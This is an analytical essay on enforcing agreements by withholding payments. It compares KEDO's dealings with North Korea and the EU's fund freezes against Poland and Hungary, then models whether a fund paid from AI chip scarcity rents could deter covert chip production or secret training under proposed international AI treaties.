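The paying side soon fell behind. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, and oil shipments were often late because the US Congress disliked the deal and was slow to fund it. North Korea also caused some of the delay. In 1996, for example, one of its submarines ran aground in South Korea with armed infiltrators aboard, and the project stalled for months. By 2002 North Korea had good reason to doubt that it would ever get the reactors, which were worth far more than the oil, so the threat to withhold them had lost much of its force.

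Enriching uranium is a second route to a bomb. It needs no reactor and can take place in buildings that satellites can't easily identify. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. North Korea later denied having admitted this, and US intelligence agencies became less certain about how far the programme had progressed. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant, which proves a programme existed by then but not when it began.

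The online encyclopedia entry *Agreed Framework* quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal at the State Department until 2000, as saying that the United States had known of North Korea's cheating since 1998. If so, KEDO's members kept paying for oil for about four years, roughly two million tons in all, after their leading member learned of the breach. They had a reason to continue, because stopping the oil over a suspected enrichment programme would have endangered the plutonium freeze, which inspectors could see was working.

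On 14 November 2002 KEDO's board suspended oil shipments to North Korea, starting with December's. It would resume them only if North Korea took "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the enrichment programme (Kerr, *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*, 2002). The board debated at length before deciding, and it let a tanker already at sea deliver its 47,000 tons (Los Angeles Times, *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea*, 2002).

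A week later North Korea's foreign ministry called the decision "a wanton violation" of the Agreed Framework, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *'Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse'* (2002). North Korea also barred KEDO from checking how the country used the oil, according to a South Korean official in reports summarised by the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 22 November, 2002* (2002). It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted the reactor soon afterwards.

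By late 2003 North Korea claimed to have extracted the plutonium from its stored fuel, though Arms Control Today noted that nobody outside the country could confirm this. KEDO kept building the new reactors for a year after it stopped the oil shipments, then suspended construction. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

### Eight years bought, or a threat that failed

Supporters of the deal point out that North Korea never completed the two larger reactors, even after the freeze ended. In November 2002 the CIA estimated that, once finished, they could have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for dozens of weapons. The oil cost perhaps 75 million dollars a year for eight years, which was cheap if it prevented North Korea from finishing the reactors.

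Critics reply that the same payments failed to stop the enrichment programme. North Korea collected the oil while it looked for another way to make a bomb, and when the oil stopped, it had no reason to leave the plutonium alone. The Congressional Research Service also reports that US intelligence thought North Korea had probably made at least one weapon already, so the payments probably came too late to prevent the first one.

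Both sides can be right, because they are describing different programmes. The government, the payer and the payment were the same for both, and the main difference was whether inspectors were present. North Korea kept the promise that inspectors could check but apparently broke the other one. This is about as close as real events come to a test of whether detection matters, but it is far from a clean test. Reactors are easy to bomb, which gave North Korea another reason to keep them idle, and it may have started enrichment as insurance in case the new reactors never came.

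The decision to stop the oil is harder to defend. The CIA estimated that an enrichment plant might be ready by the middle of the decade, but the stored fuel at Yongbyon already held enough plutonium for several bombs. By punishing North Korea for the slower route to a bomb, KEDO gave up its leverage over the faster one. But continuing to pay would have shown North Korea that cheating carried no penalty. KEDO could have cut only part of the oil and kept supplying the rest on condition that the freeze held, but nobody knows whether North Korea would have accepted that.

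### How the European Union can withhold money

The European Union (EU) had little trouble detecting that Poland and Hungary were bringing their courts under political control, because they did it mostly through published laws. The difficulty was getting other governments to act.

The EU treaty's oldest remedy, Article 7, can end in the loss of a state's voting rights. But every other member state must first agree that there has been a serious and persistent breach, so Poland and Hungary could protect each other. Three newer rules put money at risk instead:

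- Under the conditionality regulation of 2020, the Council of the EU, in which member governments vote, can suspend funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. It decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the population.
- Cohesion funds, which support poorer regions, depend on "enabling conditions" such as independent courts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, judges whether a state has met them.
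- The recovery fund set up after the pandemic pays only when a state reaches agreed milestones, which the Commission also assesses.

The Commission had first proposed a tougher version of the regulation, in which penalties would stand unless a qualified majority of member states voted them down. The member states changed this so that a qualified majority had to approve penalties. Poland and Hungary then blocked the EU's seven-year budget in late 2020, and lifted their veto once the Commission agreed not to use the regulation until the EU's top court had ruled on it. The Commission sent Hungary its first formal notice in April 2022, according to slides from the Council of the European Union.

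### Poland

From late 2015 Poland's governing party, Law and Justice, took control of the constitutional court and of the body that nominates judges, and created a chamber that could discipline judges. The EU approved a recovery plan for Poland worth about 35 billion euros in June 2022, but made payment depend on changes to this disciplinary system. The government replaced the chamber with a new one and passed a further law in 2023. President Andrzej Duda referred that law to the constitutional court, where it stalled. The EU's top court had meanwhile fined Poland a million euros a day, which it later halved, and the Commission deducted the fines from Poland's other EU money.

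None of this made the government give up its hold on the courts. It lost its majority in October 2023 to a coalition under Donald Tusk, who had campaigned on getting the money released. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to 137 billion euros, about 60 billion of it from an enlarged recovery plan and the rest from cohesion funds.

Tusk's government had produced an action plan and moved to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. It had passed few of the promised laws, and Duda could block those it did pass. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded Duda in August 2025, had the backing of Law and Justice. The Commission had therefore paid largely because of what a new government intended to do, and it kept paying when the reforms stalled. By the autumn of 2026 it was running out of payments to withhold, because the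 recovery fund required every member state to finish its reforms by the end of August and submit its last claim by the end of September.

### Hungary under Orbán

The EU has used the conditionality regulation only against Hungary. In September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending 65 per cent of the money for three cohesion programmes, according to the European Commission's *EU budget*. Viktor Orbán's government offered 17 corrective measures, including an Integrity Authority to watch over EU spending. In November the Commission found that Hungary had not carried out central parts of these measures, according to eucrim's *Council Adopted Historic Decision on Budget Protection vis-à-vis Hungary*.

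In December the Council suspended 55 per cent, or 6.3 billion euros. Only Hungary and Poland voted against the suspension, according to Telex's *Hungary starts year with loss of more than €1 billion* (2026). They have about a tenth of the EU's population between them, so they could not block the decision.

Each year's share of the funds also lapsed for good if the Council did not lift the suspension within two years. Hungary lost 1.04 billion euros at the end of 2024 and another 1.08 billion a year later, Telex reports. The losses took effect without a vote, so no government could quietly waive them. Hungary's EU minister, János Bóka, said that Hungary had met every condition and would use "all legal and political means" to get the rest, according to Brussels Signal's *Hungary loses €1 billion in EU funds for ‘political reasons’* (2024).

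Despite the losses, Hungary did not make the missing reforms while Orbán was in office. His government did strengthen a council of judges in 2023, which helped Hungary get other money, but kept refusing to join the European prosecutor's office. Fortune (2025) reported in January that 19 billion euros was still frozen. Hungary found a little money elsewhere, including a billion-euro loan from Chinese banks in 2024.

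### Did the Commission pay for a vote?

On 13 December 2023 the Commission released about 10.2 billion euros of Hungary's cohesion money, in a decision it did not publish, according to eucrim's *AG*. EU leaders met the next day to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to veto. He left the room and the others agreed without him. The European Parliament suspects a bargain and took the Commission to court, as Freund (2026), in *EU Advocate General*, describes. (Daniel Freund, a Green member of the Parliament, is one of Orbán's sharpest critics.)

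The Commission argues that it had to pay because Hungary had met the agreed technical conditions on its courts, according to Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*. Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's top court, disagreed in a non-binding opinion in February 2026. She said the Commission may not pay until the required reforms are in force and effectively applied, and proposed annulling its decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026).

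An unlawful payment is not necessarily a bribe. Orbán also blocked 50 billion euros of aid for Ukraine at the same summit and gave way only in February 2024, so if there was a deal, the EU got only part of what it wanted. Still, the timing and the lack of published reasons make it reasonable to suspect one. There was a similar coincidence in December 2022, when Hungary dropped its veto on an 18-billion-euro loan to Ukraine in the same week that governments settled on 55 per cent instead of 65, a difference of about 1.1 billion euros. The Commission could point out that Hungary had made some progress by then.

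It may matter who had the power to release the money. The Commission could release the 10.2 billion on its own, and did so after a year. A qualified majority of governments had to approve releasing the 6.3 billion, and none of it was released while Orbán was in office. The conditions on the two sums differed, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits Stone's finding that powerful IMF members help their clients most when someone has to decide whether payments resume.

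### After the election of April 2026

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party won enough seats to change the constitution. On 29 May Magyar and the Commission agreed on how Hungary could get 16.4 billion euros. In all, Hungary had to meet 27 "super-milestones" and more than 100 other targets, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. Magyar denied any link between the money and the opening of the first stage of Ukraine's membership talks, according to Pala (2026), *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*.

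His government quickly joined the European prosecutor's office, gave the Integrity Authority more powers, tightened the rules on public contracts and began closing the foundations through which Orbán's allies had controlled universities. It reported its reforms on 9 September, and the Commission accepted them two weeks later. On 13 October the Council lifted the 2022 suspension by qualified majority, according to Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026). This freed the 4.2 billion euros that had not lapsed. About 2.2 billion euros of other cohesion money was still withheld, mainly over academic freedom.

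The remaining €10 billion, from the recovery fund, was close to payment by late November. The Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of 127 milestones and partly met the last, a report on the effectiveness of its tax rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) quoted sources saying that the deduction for this would be "minimal". The Commission has promised to make all approved payments by 31 December, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Brüsszel részlegesen jóváhagyott 10 milliárd eurót az EU-pénzeinkből* (2026). Világgazdaság's *Karnyújtásnyira vannak az uniós milliárdok* (2026) reported that, according to treasury figures, the new government had not yet received any money from the deal.

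The most one can say about withholding's role in Orbán's defeat is that the frozen funds gave the opposition a good argument. Magyar promised voters that he would bring the money home, and The Independent's *EU legal adviser says billions in funding for Hungary were wrongly released* reports that the shortfall had contributed to years of economic stagnation. But voters were also angry about corruption, and Orbán had won easily in April 2022, when the EU was already holding back Hungary's recovery money. If withholding worked in Hungary and Poland, it worked through the voters and took years.

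### How the cases compare

The table's figures for the economy are approximate. The North Korea figure assumes an oil price of $150 a ton and uses the South Korean central bank's estimate of North Korea's national income, about $17 billion.

| | North Korea | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Oil worth about 0.4% of national income a year, plus two reactors | Up to €137 billion, about 18% of one year's output, spread over several years and partly loans | €19 billion in early 2025, about 9% of one year's output |
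| How the breach came to light | Intelligence, apparently by 1998 | Published laws, from 2015 | Mostly published laws, over a decade |
| Payer's resolve | Kept paying for about four years, then stopped the oil completely | Held firm until the government changed, then paid on promises | Released €10.2 billion early; let €2.1 billion lapse |
| What the state could do in return | Make plutonium, expel inspectors | Veto EU decisions | Veto EU decisions, especially on Ukraine |

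The larger payments did not move the governments in office much further than the small one had. Orbán and Law and Justice valued control over courts and contracts because it helped keep them in power, and no grant could easily make up for losing that. North Korea's leaders probably saw the bomb the same way, and the earlier formula requires very large payments when a government values something this much.

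Three cases can't prove much, and these are closer to two, since Poland and Hungary faced the same payer under similar rules and watched each other's disputes. If governing parties lose half of all elections anyway, both governments would lose a quarter of the time even if the frozen money made no difference to voters. These cases are also well known because the threat failed at first. As with the IMF, there is little record of the governments that the threat deterred, so a list of famous disputes makes withholding look less effective than it is.

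### When the state hits back

In both disputes, withholding payment could harm the payer, which the earlier model left out. North Korea could turn the frozen plutonium into bombs, and Hungary could hold up wartime aid to Ukraine. A payer that expects such a response will hesitate to withhold, and the state knows this, so deterring the same breach takes a larger payment.

Retaliation can also leave the payer less able to check compliance. After North Korea expelled the inspectors, nobody could check its claims about plutonium, so penalising one breach that had been hard to detect made the rest of the programme hard to monitor. The EU did not have this problem with Hungary, whose laws stayed public and whose courts and accounts remained open to EU scrutiny.

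The EU partly solved the problem of offenders vetoing their own penalties by letting a majority decide whether to withhold money. This works only while the other governments don't badly need the offender to drop a veto on something else. States that fear a future penalty can also attack the rule before anyone uses it on them, as Poland and Hungary did in 2020. The EU's budget for 2028–34 again needs every government's consent, and Italy has called for it not to make funding conditional on the rule of law, according to Il Foglio's *Funds released to Hungary* (2026).

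## Could payments from chip rents deter covert chip production or AI training?

Poland and Hungary fought a rule that was close to becoming law. A fund financed by the scarcity rent on AI chips is much further off, because no binding international agreement limits how many of these chips the world may make or how large a model anyone may train. Any estimate of how the fund would work therefore uses mostly assumed numbers.

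### Where things stand in late 2026

In September, the United States and China at least set up a dialogue on AI, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and they agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

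Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers how armies use AI and doesn't limit how many chips a country makes or what it trains. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

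The United States and China still disagree about chips. Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such controls affect who can buy chips, but they don't cap world output. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

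Some legislators want to go much further, with bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the American bill in September (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would let the government break up companies that violate the ban and imprison their executives, and Sanders plans to revive it in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). On 30 November, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a legal speed limit but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Penalties in national law fall on domestic companies and give foreign governments no reason to limit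 their own AI development.

### How published proposals would enforce limits

One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

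The draft also requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) in a monitored building. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so anyone who stayed under the chip limit could break the training limit only very slowly.

If a state broke the rules, the coalition's council could order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Protective Actions include cyber-sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The draft's main reward is access to the more powerful AI equipment, which only members could own or run. Its enforcement articles contain no compliance payment that the council could withhold, and the council's members would pay the running costs.

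Losing access to AI services is the suspension of a right, as when Mauritania faced losing its Article 5 status. It might matter more than cash to a country whose companies depend on AI. But cutting off the whole country would also hurt innocent hospitals and businesses, so other members might hesitate.

The draft is weakest against the two countries that lead it, the United States and China. They are the council's only initial members, and the council acts by consensus. On the draft's wording, it could not find either country in breach without that country's consent, and each could block a special inspection of its own sites. The council's enforcement probability q is therefore close to zero for these two. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's intelligence services watching the other, and on the right of any member to take Protective Actions.

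*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals, including MIRI's. Two include caps on chip production. None of the listed measures is a payment to a state, but the comparison leaves out penalties and institutions, so another proposal could still include such a payment.

### How likely is detection?

Any payment scheme depends on the chance that somebody discovers a breach, and this chance differs greatly between a secret factory, chips diverted from a known factory, and training on hidden chips. The table's values for this chance, p, are guesses based on what verification researchers think inspectors could find.

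| Breach | Likely detection | Likely delay | Yearly p assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret factory for advanced chips | Almost certain | Found before it makes anything | 0.9 |
| Chips diverted from a known factory | Good if inspectors track every chip, poor if not | Months with tracking, over a year without | 0.5 |
| Training on hidden chips | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Possibly found after the training is over | 0.1 |

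Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips today, and expect this to remain true for some years. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory would need help from suppliers that inspectors can easily watch. If simpler chips become good enough for dangerous AI, secret factories will become more feasible, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain easier to find than hidden data centres.

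For known factories, the usual proposal is to register each chip when the factory makes it and track it until it is installed in a monitored building. The next count should then reveal any missing chips. Current export controls have no such system, and enforcement is slow. The United States has spent more than a year investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, smuggled chips to China, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy triggers fresh US push*. The suspicion may prove wrong, but under a treaty, a delay that long would leave plenty of time to use smuggled chips.

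Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the world has about 20.2 million of the most advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to their owners but located only 15 per cent in particular buildings, though it searched only large sites. Hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a treaty's enforcers would have to find them when it took effect. After that the task should get easier, provided that every new chip is entered in the register.

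Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. They think most of the technical methods need years of research before they can be used. Physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them, and whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work.

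A training run can be short, so it may finish before inspectors find the hidden site, even if they have a decent chance of finding it within a year. For example, a one in five chance of detection in a year is only about a 7 per cent chance in four months.

Detection is also likely to get harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, matching a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below their proposed treaty's monitoring threshold. They would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient.

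### Covert chips for sale: why the rent cancels out

Consider first a state that would make chips in secret only to sell them. Let R be the scarcity rent on each chip, Q the number the cap allows each year, t the share of the rent that the levy takes, and n the number of states that share the money equally. Each state then receives

B = tRQ/n

a year. If it makes k covert chips a year at the normal cost and sells them at the capped price, it gains G = Rk. Putting both into the earlier condition for a yearly gain, B ≥ G(1 − d)/(dpq), gives

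k ≤ (tQ/n) × dpq/(1 − d).

The rent R cancels out because doubling it doubles both each compliance payment and the profit on each covert chip. A fund that grows because chips become scarcer is therefore no better at deterring covert production.

Suppose the cap is 10 million chips a year, the levy takes half the rent, and 20 states share the proceeds equally. Each state's annual payment then equals the rent on 250,000 chips. Let d be 0.9 and pq be 0.06, which combines a one in five chance of discovery with a three in ten chance that the payer acts on it. A state would then expect to profit from any covert scheme that makes more than about 135,000 chips a year, so the threat of losing the payment would deter only smaller schemes. If the state could keep selling chips after losing its payments, that limit would fall to about 88,000.

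These schemes would provide substantial computing power. If each chip matched an H100 and ran at half speed, 135,000 of them could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft in about four hours.

A tighter cap weakens the threat. Cutting Q to 5 million would raise the price of chips and might increase revenue, but the deterred quantity would fall to about 67,500 because it depends on the number of legal chips, not their price. Paying fewer states would strengthen the threat against those still paid. With ten recipients instead of 20, the deterred quantity under the original cap would double to 270,000.

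The rent cancels exactly only if covert chips cost no more to make than legal ones. They would probably cost more, and in that case higher rents weaken deterrence. Suppose the rent is 15,000 dollars per chip and secrecy adds 10,000 dollars to the cost of each chip. A cheater then makes 5,000 dollars per chip, and the payments deter schemes of up to about 405,000 chips. If the rent doubles to 30,000 dollars, the payments double but the profit on each covert chip quadruples to 20,000 dollars, so the limit falls to about 203,000 chips.

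The calculation also holds p fixed, although a bigger scheme should be easier to find. To deter a state from making a million covert chips a year, pq would have to be at least 0.44. If p is 0.9, the table's guess for a secret factory, pq would reach that level if the payer acted on half of its discoveries. Payments could therefore deter small schemes while inspectors find large ones.

Withholding payments looks more promising for covert chip production than it was for CFC-11, where small workshops cheated while the government received the money. An advanced chip factory is so large and so dependent on foreign suppliers that its government would almost certainly know about it. Chip diversion is closer to the CFC-11 case, because a handful of employees and traders could profit without their government's knowledge.

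### Covert training: a prize of one trillion dollars

A state that trains a powerful model in secret wants the model itself, and it may need to succeed only once. The earlier formula for a prize won once gives the yearly payment needed to deter it, with the model as the prize. Assuming the same 30 per cent yearly chance of success, the payment must be about 1.7 per cent of the model's value to the state if the payer is likely to find and punish the attempt (pq = 0.6), and about 8.2 per cent if the payer is unlikely to do so (pq = 0.06).

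Nobody knows how much a government would value such a model. If the value is one trillion dollars, the fund would have to pay each tempted state between 17 and 82 billion dollars a year.

Chip sales give a rough idea of how much a levy could raise. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of 107.6 billion dollars for the three months to 25 October 2026, or about 430 billion a year at that rate. A 20 per cent levy on that revenue would raise about 86 billion a year, or 8.6 billion for each of ten states. This is about half of the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one. A payment of 8.6 billion would deter a state that valued the prize at no more than about 104 billion dollars in the pessimistic case, or 516 billion in the optimistic one.

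Revenue includes the cost of making the chips, so it does not measure rent. The company as a whole had an operating income of 77.5 billion dollars in the same quarter, so it could in principle pay the levy from its profits. But those profits reflect market power rather than scarcity rent. A cap would reduce the number of chips sold and raise their price, so total revenue could rise or fall. Nvidia's competitors would also pay the levy. The 86 billion dollars shows only the scale of the industry and is not a forecast of the fund's income.

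The other inputs are no more certain. With the table's guess of 0.1 for p, even a payer that acted on every discovery would need to offer 73 billion a year, and one that acted on three in ten would need to offer 91 billion. Acting on more discoveries reduces the required payment much less here than it does with chips for sale, because the state will probably win the prize before anyone finds out.

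The formula also assumes that the attempt ends when the payments stop. A government could instead carry on training, as North Korea carried on developing its bomb. If nothing else stopped it, it would eventually succeed, and the fund would have to offer about 100 billion dollars a year however good the inspectors were. The required payment is higher still in the earlier variant, in which a state wins in secret and keeps drawing its payments. In the pessimistic case, the fund would have to offer 52 per cent of the prize each year, or 520 billion dollars, which is more than Nvidia's data-centre business takes in.

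The value of the prize could also be far below a trillion. A government that agreed with MIRI about superintelligence would not want to build one. It might still train in secret if it feared that a rival would build one first, or believed it could stop just short of the danger. Convincing governments that the danger is real, or that their rivals have stopped, could therefore deter secret training more than any payment the fund could afford.

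### Which states withholding could reach

The states that matter most to a chip treaty are not the ones that most need its money.

| States | What they could do in secret | Effect of losing the payment | Stronger pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip producers, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Divert chips or equipment | Small, because their industries pay in more than they get back | Loss of permission to produce or export |
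| States without chip industries | Host hidden chips or let smugglers operate | Large for poor states, small for rich ones | Loss of access to chips and AI services |
| The United States and China | Any of these, and advanced training | Negligible | What the other would do in response |

Suppose a country's factories make half of the 10 million legal chips, each chip earns $15,000 in rent, and a levy takes half of that rent. The country's firms would send the fund $37.5 billion a year and keep the other $37.5 billion, while its government would receive $3.75 billion as one of 20 recipients. If the fund stopped paying the government, the government could retaliate by ceasing to collect the levy, and the fund would lose ten times as much as it had saved.

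Withdrawing the producer's right to make chips would be a far stronger threat, because it would put 37.5 billion a year at risk. But the fund would lose half its income and chip buyers would lose half the supply, so the other members would be reluctant to do it. Taiwan adds a legal difficulty, because it might not be able to join when many states don't recognise it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections, which it accepts although it is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

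Withholding should work best on poor states without chip industries. If all 190 or so countries shared 86 billion dollars equally, each would get about 450 million a year, nearly 200 times the total that the ozone treaty's fund has approved for Mauritania. Few of these poor states could train an advanced model themselves, so the payments would deter little covert training by their own governments. But others could hide chips in almost any country, and a government that stands to lose 450 million dollars has good reason to register the chips on its territory, train its customs officers and let inspectors in.

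A rich state with no chip industry, such as a large oil exporter, is harder to influence with payments. It could buy chips and hire researchers, and it could replace a lost payment from its own budget. Losing access to chips would matter much more than losing the payment, because the state couldn't buy them if producers refused to sell.

The money is close to irrelevant for the United States and China. A payment of 8.6 billion dollars is less than a third of the 28.1 billion that Nvidia returned to its shareholders in the same quarter. Both governments see AI as a source of military and economic power, and either could defy a vote against it. A government that cheated would lose the other's restraint, as under the treaty on missile defences. That prospect could deter both if each could detect the other's breach in time to respond, but a fund would add little to that deterrent.

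### Designing the payments

A well-designed fund could raise p and q even though it can't change what a state wants.

The fund could pay in arrears, for example by releasing the money for each year three years later, after inspectors have had time to look. Once the scheme is running, this adds little deterrence, because a state that receives 8.6 billion dollars every January has the same future income to lose whether the money is for last year or for three years ago. Arrears matter more if the treaty might end, because the state would still be owed about 26 billion dollars and so would have a reason to comply in the final years. They also let the fund refuse payment for the years in which a state cheated without cutting it off for ever. But they make joining less attractive. With d at 0.9, a three-year wait makes the whole stream worth 27 per cent less to a new member, before counting the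 risk that the fund will collapse.

Deposits could deter states that are too rich to care about a payment. In the example with a rent of 15,000 dollars and 20 recipients, each recipient gets 3.75 billion dollars a year, and one that cheats risks losing later payments worth 33.75 billion today. A deposit of that size would deter covert sales equally well without the fund having to pay anything out. But in the laboratory experiments, deposits worked well mainly when everyone had to join, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to leave tens of billions of dollars with a holder that the other might influence. Chip-producing states are better candidates, since their firms could build up a deposit from part of the rent they keep.

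Automatic suspension would raise q, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.9, because payments would stop on a finding of breach unless members voted to continue them. With p still at 0.2, the number of covert chips deterred would triple to about 405,000 a year, but the payment needed to deter a state from seeking the trillion-dollar prize would fall only from $82 billion to $58 billion. The IMF's record suggests that the rule for restarting payments needs to be equally firm.

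Automatic rules also need a clear trigger, and evidence of secret training will often be ambiguous. A satellite image of a building that uses a lot of electricity doesn't prove that anyone is training a model there. If the fund suspends payments on weak evidence, honest states will lose money too and have less reason to comply, but if it waits for proof, the training may be finished before it acts.

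Someone therefore has to judge the evidence, and that person should not answer to the accused. In MIRI's draft, the council appoints the head of the technical body and can recall them at any time, and either founding member can use the council to veto the body's decisions. An arbiter with a fixed term and the final say on payments would be more credible. But the best evidence would often come from intelligence services, which don't like to reveal their sources. An arbiter who can't test that evidence must either trust one rival's intelligence service or decline to penalize the other rival.

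Cutting payments in stages would avoid the all-or-nothing choice that KEDO made in North Korea. A fund could withhold 10 per cent of a payment for late reports and half for undeclared chips, and pay the rest only while inspectors are allowed to stay. Small cuts are easier to impose, so q should be higher for them. But they deter less, and a state that hoped to gain a trillion dollars by cheating would treat them as a minor expense.

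The largest cut in payments should probably be for refusing an inspection. Inspectors may never find a hidden training run, but they know at once when a government won't let them in, so p is close to one. Scher and colleagues would require access within 24 hours. If nine in ten refusals led the fund to stop paying, the payment would need to be only about an eighth of what a year without inspections is worth to the state. For an honest government, a year without inspections is worth whatever it gains by keeping its military and commercial secrets from foreign inspectors, and a fund could plausibly pay more than that. A government with a secret project would still refuse, but its refusal would alert everyone else.

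Some of the money could also go to firms, as it did to Russia's seven CFC producers. The chip industry has similarly few companies at its critical stages. A fund could pay these companies to run the tracking system, and could withhold the money if chips went missing. That would give the managers who control the factories a reason to comply.

Money from the levy could also pay researchers. In 1994 several governments set up a centre to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for AI researchers who would lose their jobs under a ban. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them a million dollars a year would cost 5 billion dollars, about 6 per cent of the hypothetical levy. Anyone who joined a secret project would risk losing the income.

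Rewarding whistleblowers may be the best use of the money. MIRI's draft protects them and offers them asylum, and its commentary considers paying them but warns that this may look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Suppose a secret project needs 150 people, and each has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 14 per cent. If a large reward raised each person's chance to three in a thousand, the overall chance would rise to 36 per cent. This assumes that they decide independently, which may not be true of colleagues who can watch each other. The fund could easily afford a reward of 100 million dollars, which would change an engineer's life. But such a reward would also attract false reports, and it would do little to persuade people whose government would imprison their relatives.

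### The best case for payments

Supporters can make the modest case that payments would persuade governments to join the treaty and accept inspections, and that membership and inspections would make every other kind of enforcement work better. They should not claim that money can outweigh a government's desire for a decisive weapon.

A treaty has to cover nearly every country, because hidden chips can be moved across borders. Many poor countries would give up future technology under a cap, though they had little say in creating the danger. Compliance payments would compensate them and give them a reason to report what is on their territory. Reporting is a visible and fairly easy duty, like supplying the data missing in Mauritania's case, so the threat to withhold payments suits it. The ozone treaty's fund also helped bring in developing countries, though trade restrictions helped too.

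Payments would also give the council a milder penalty, which the existing proposals lack. A council that can only impose sanctions or launch military strikes may do nothing about a moderate breach. Stopping a payment is cheaper and less dangerous, and the council can reverse it if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Members might therefore act sooner.

The money could come from the cap itself, which would spare the fund the overdue contributions that troubled the Multilateral Fund. North Korea's plutonium freeze suggests that even small payments can delay a dangerous project when inspectors are present. A delay of only a few years could still help people trying to make AI safe.

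### The best case against payments

Opponents can accept all of this and still think the fund would fail at its main task. It would have the least influence over the United States and China, the two states most likely to build a dangerous model, and the most over states that could never have built one. The fund could look very successful if 180 governments complied fully, even if the United States or China ignored the limits on training.

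The ozone treaty could survive some cheating because a few thousand extra tonnes of CFC-11 slowed the ozone layer's recovery without stopping it. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence must not be built even once. If they are right, reducing the number of attempts isn't enough. If ten states each had a 2 per cent chance a year of starting a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be about 87 per cent. If payments halved each state's yearly chance, the combined chance would still be about 63 per cent. Withholding also happens after a breach, when the model may already exist.

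The payments might even finance a breach. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, one yearly payment of $8.6 billion would buy roughly 275,000 H100s. Prices would be higher under a cap, and a state could not easily buy so many chips openly, but nobody could stop it from spending the money on a secret project in other ways.

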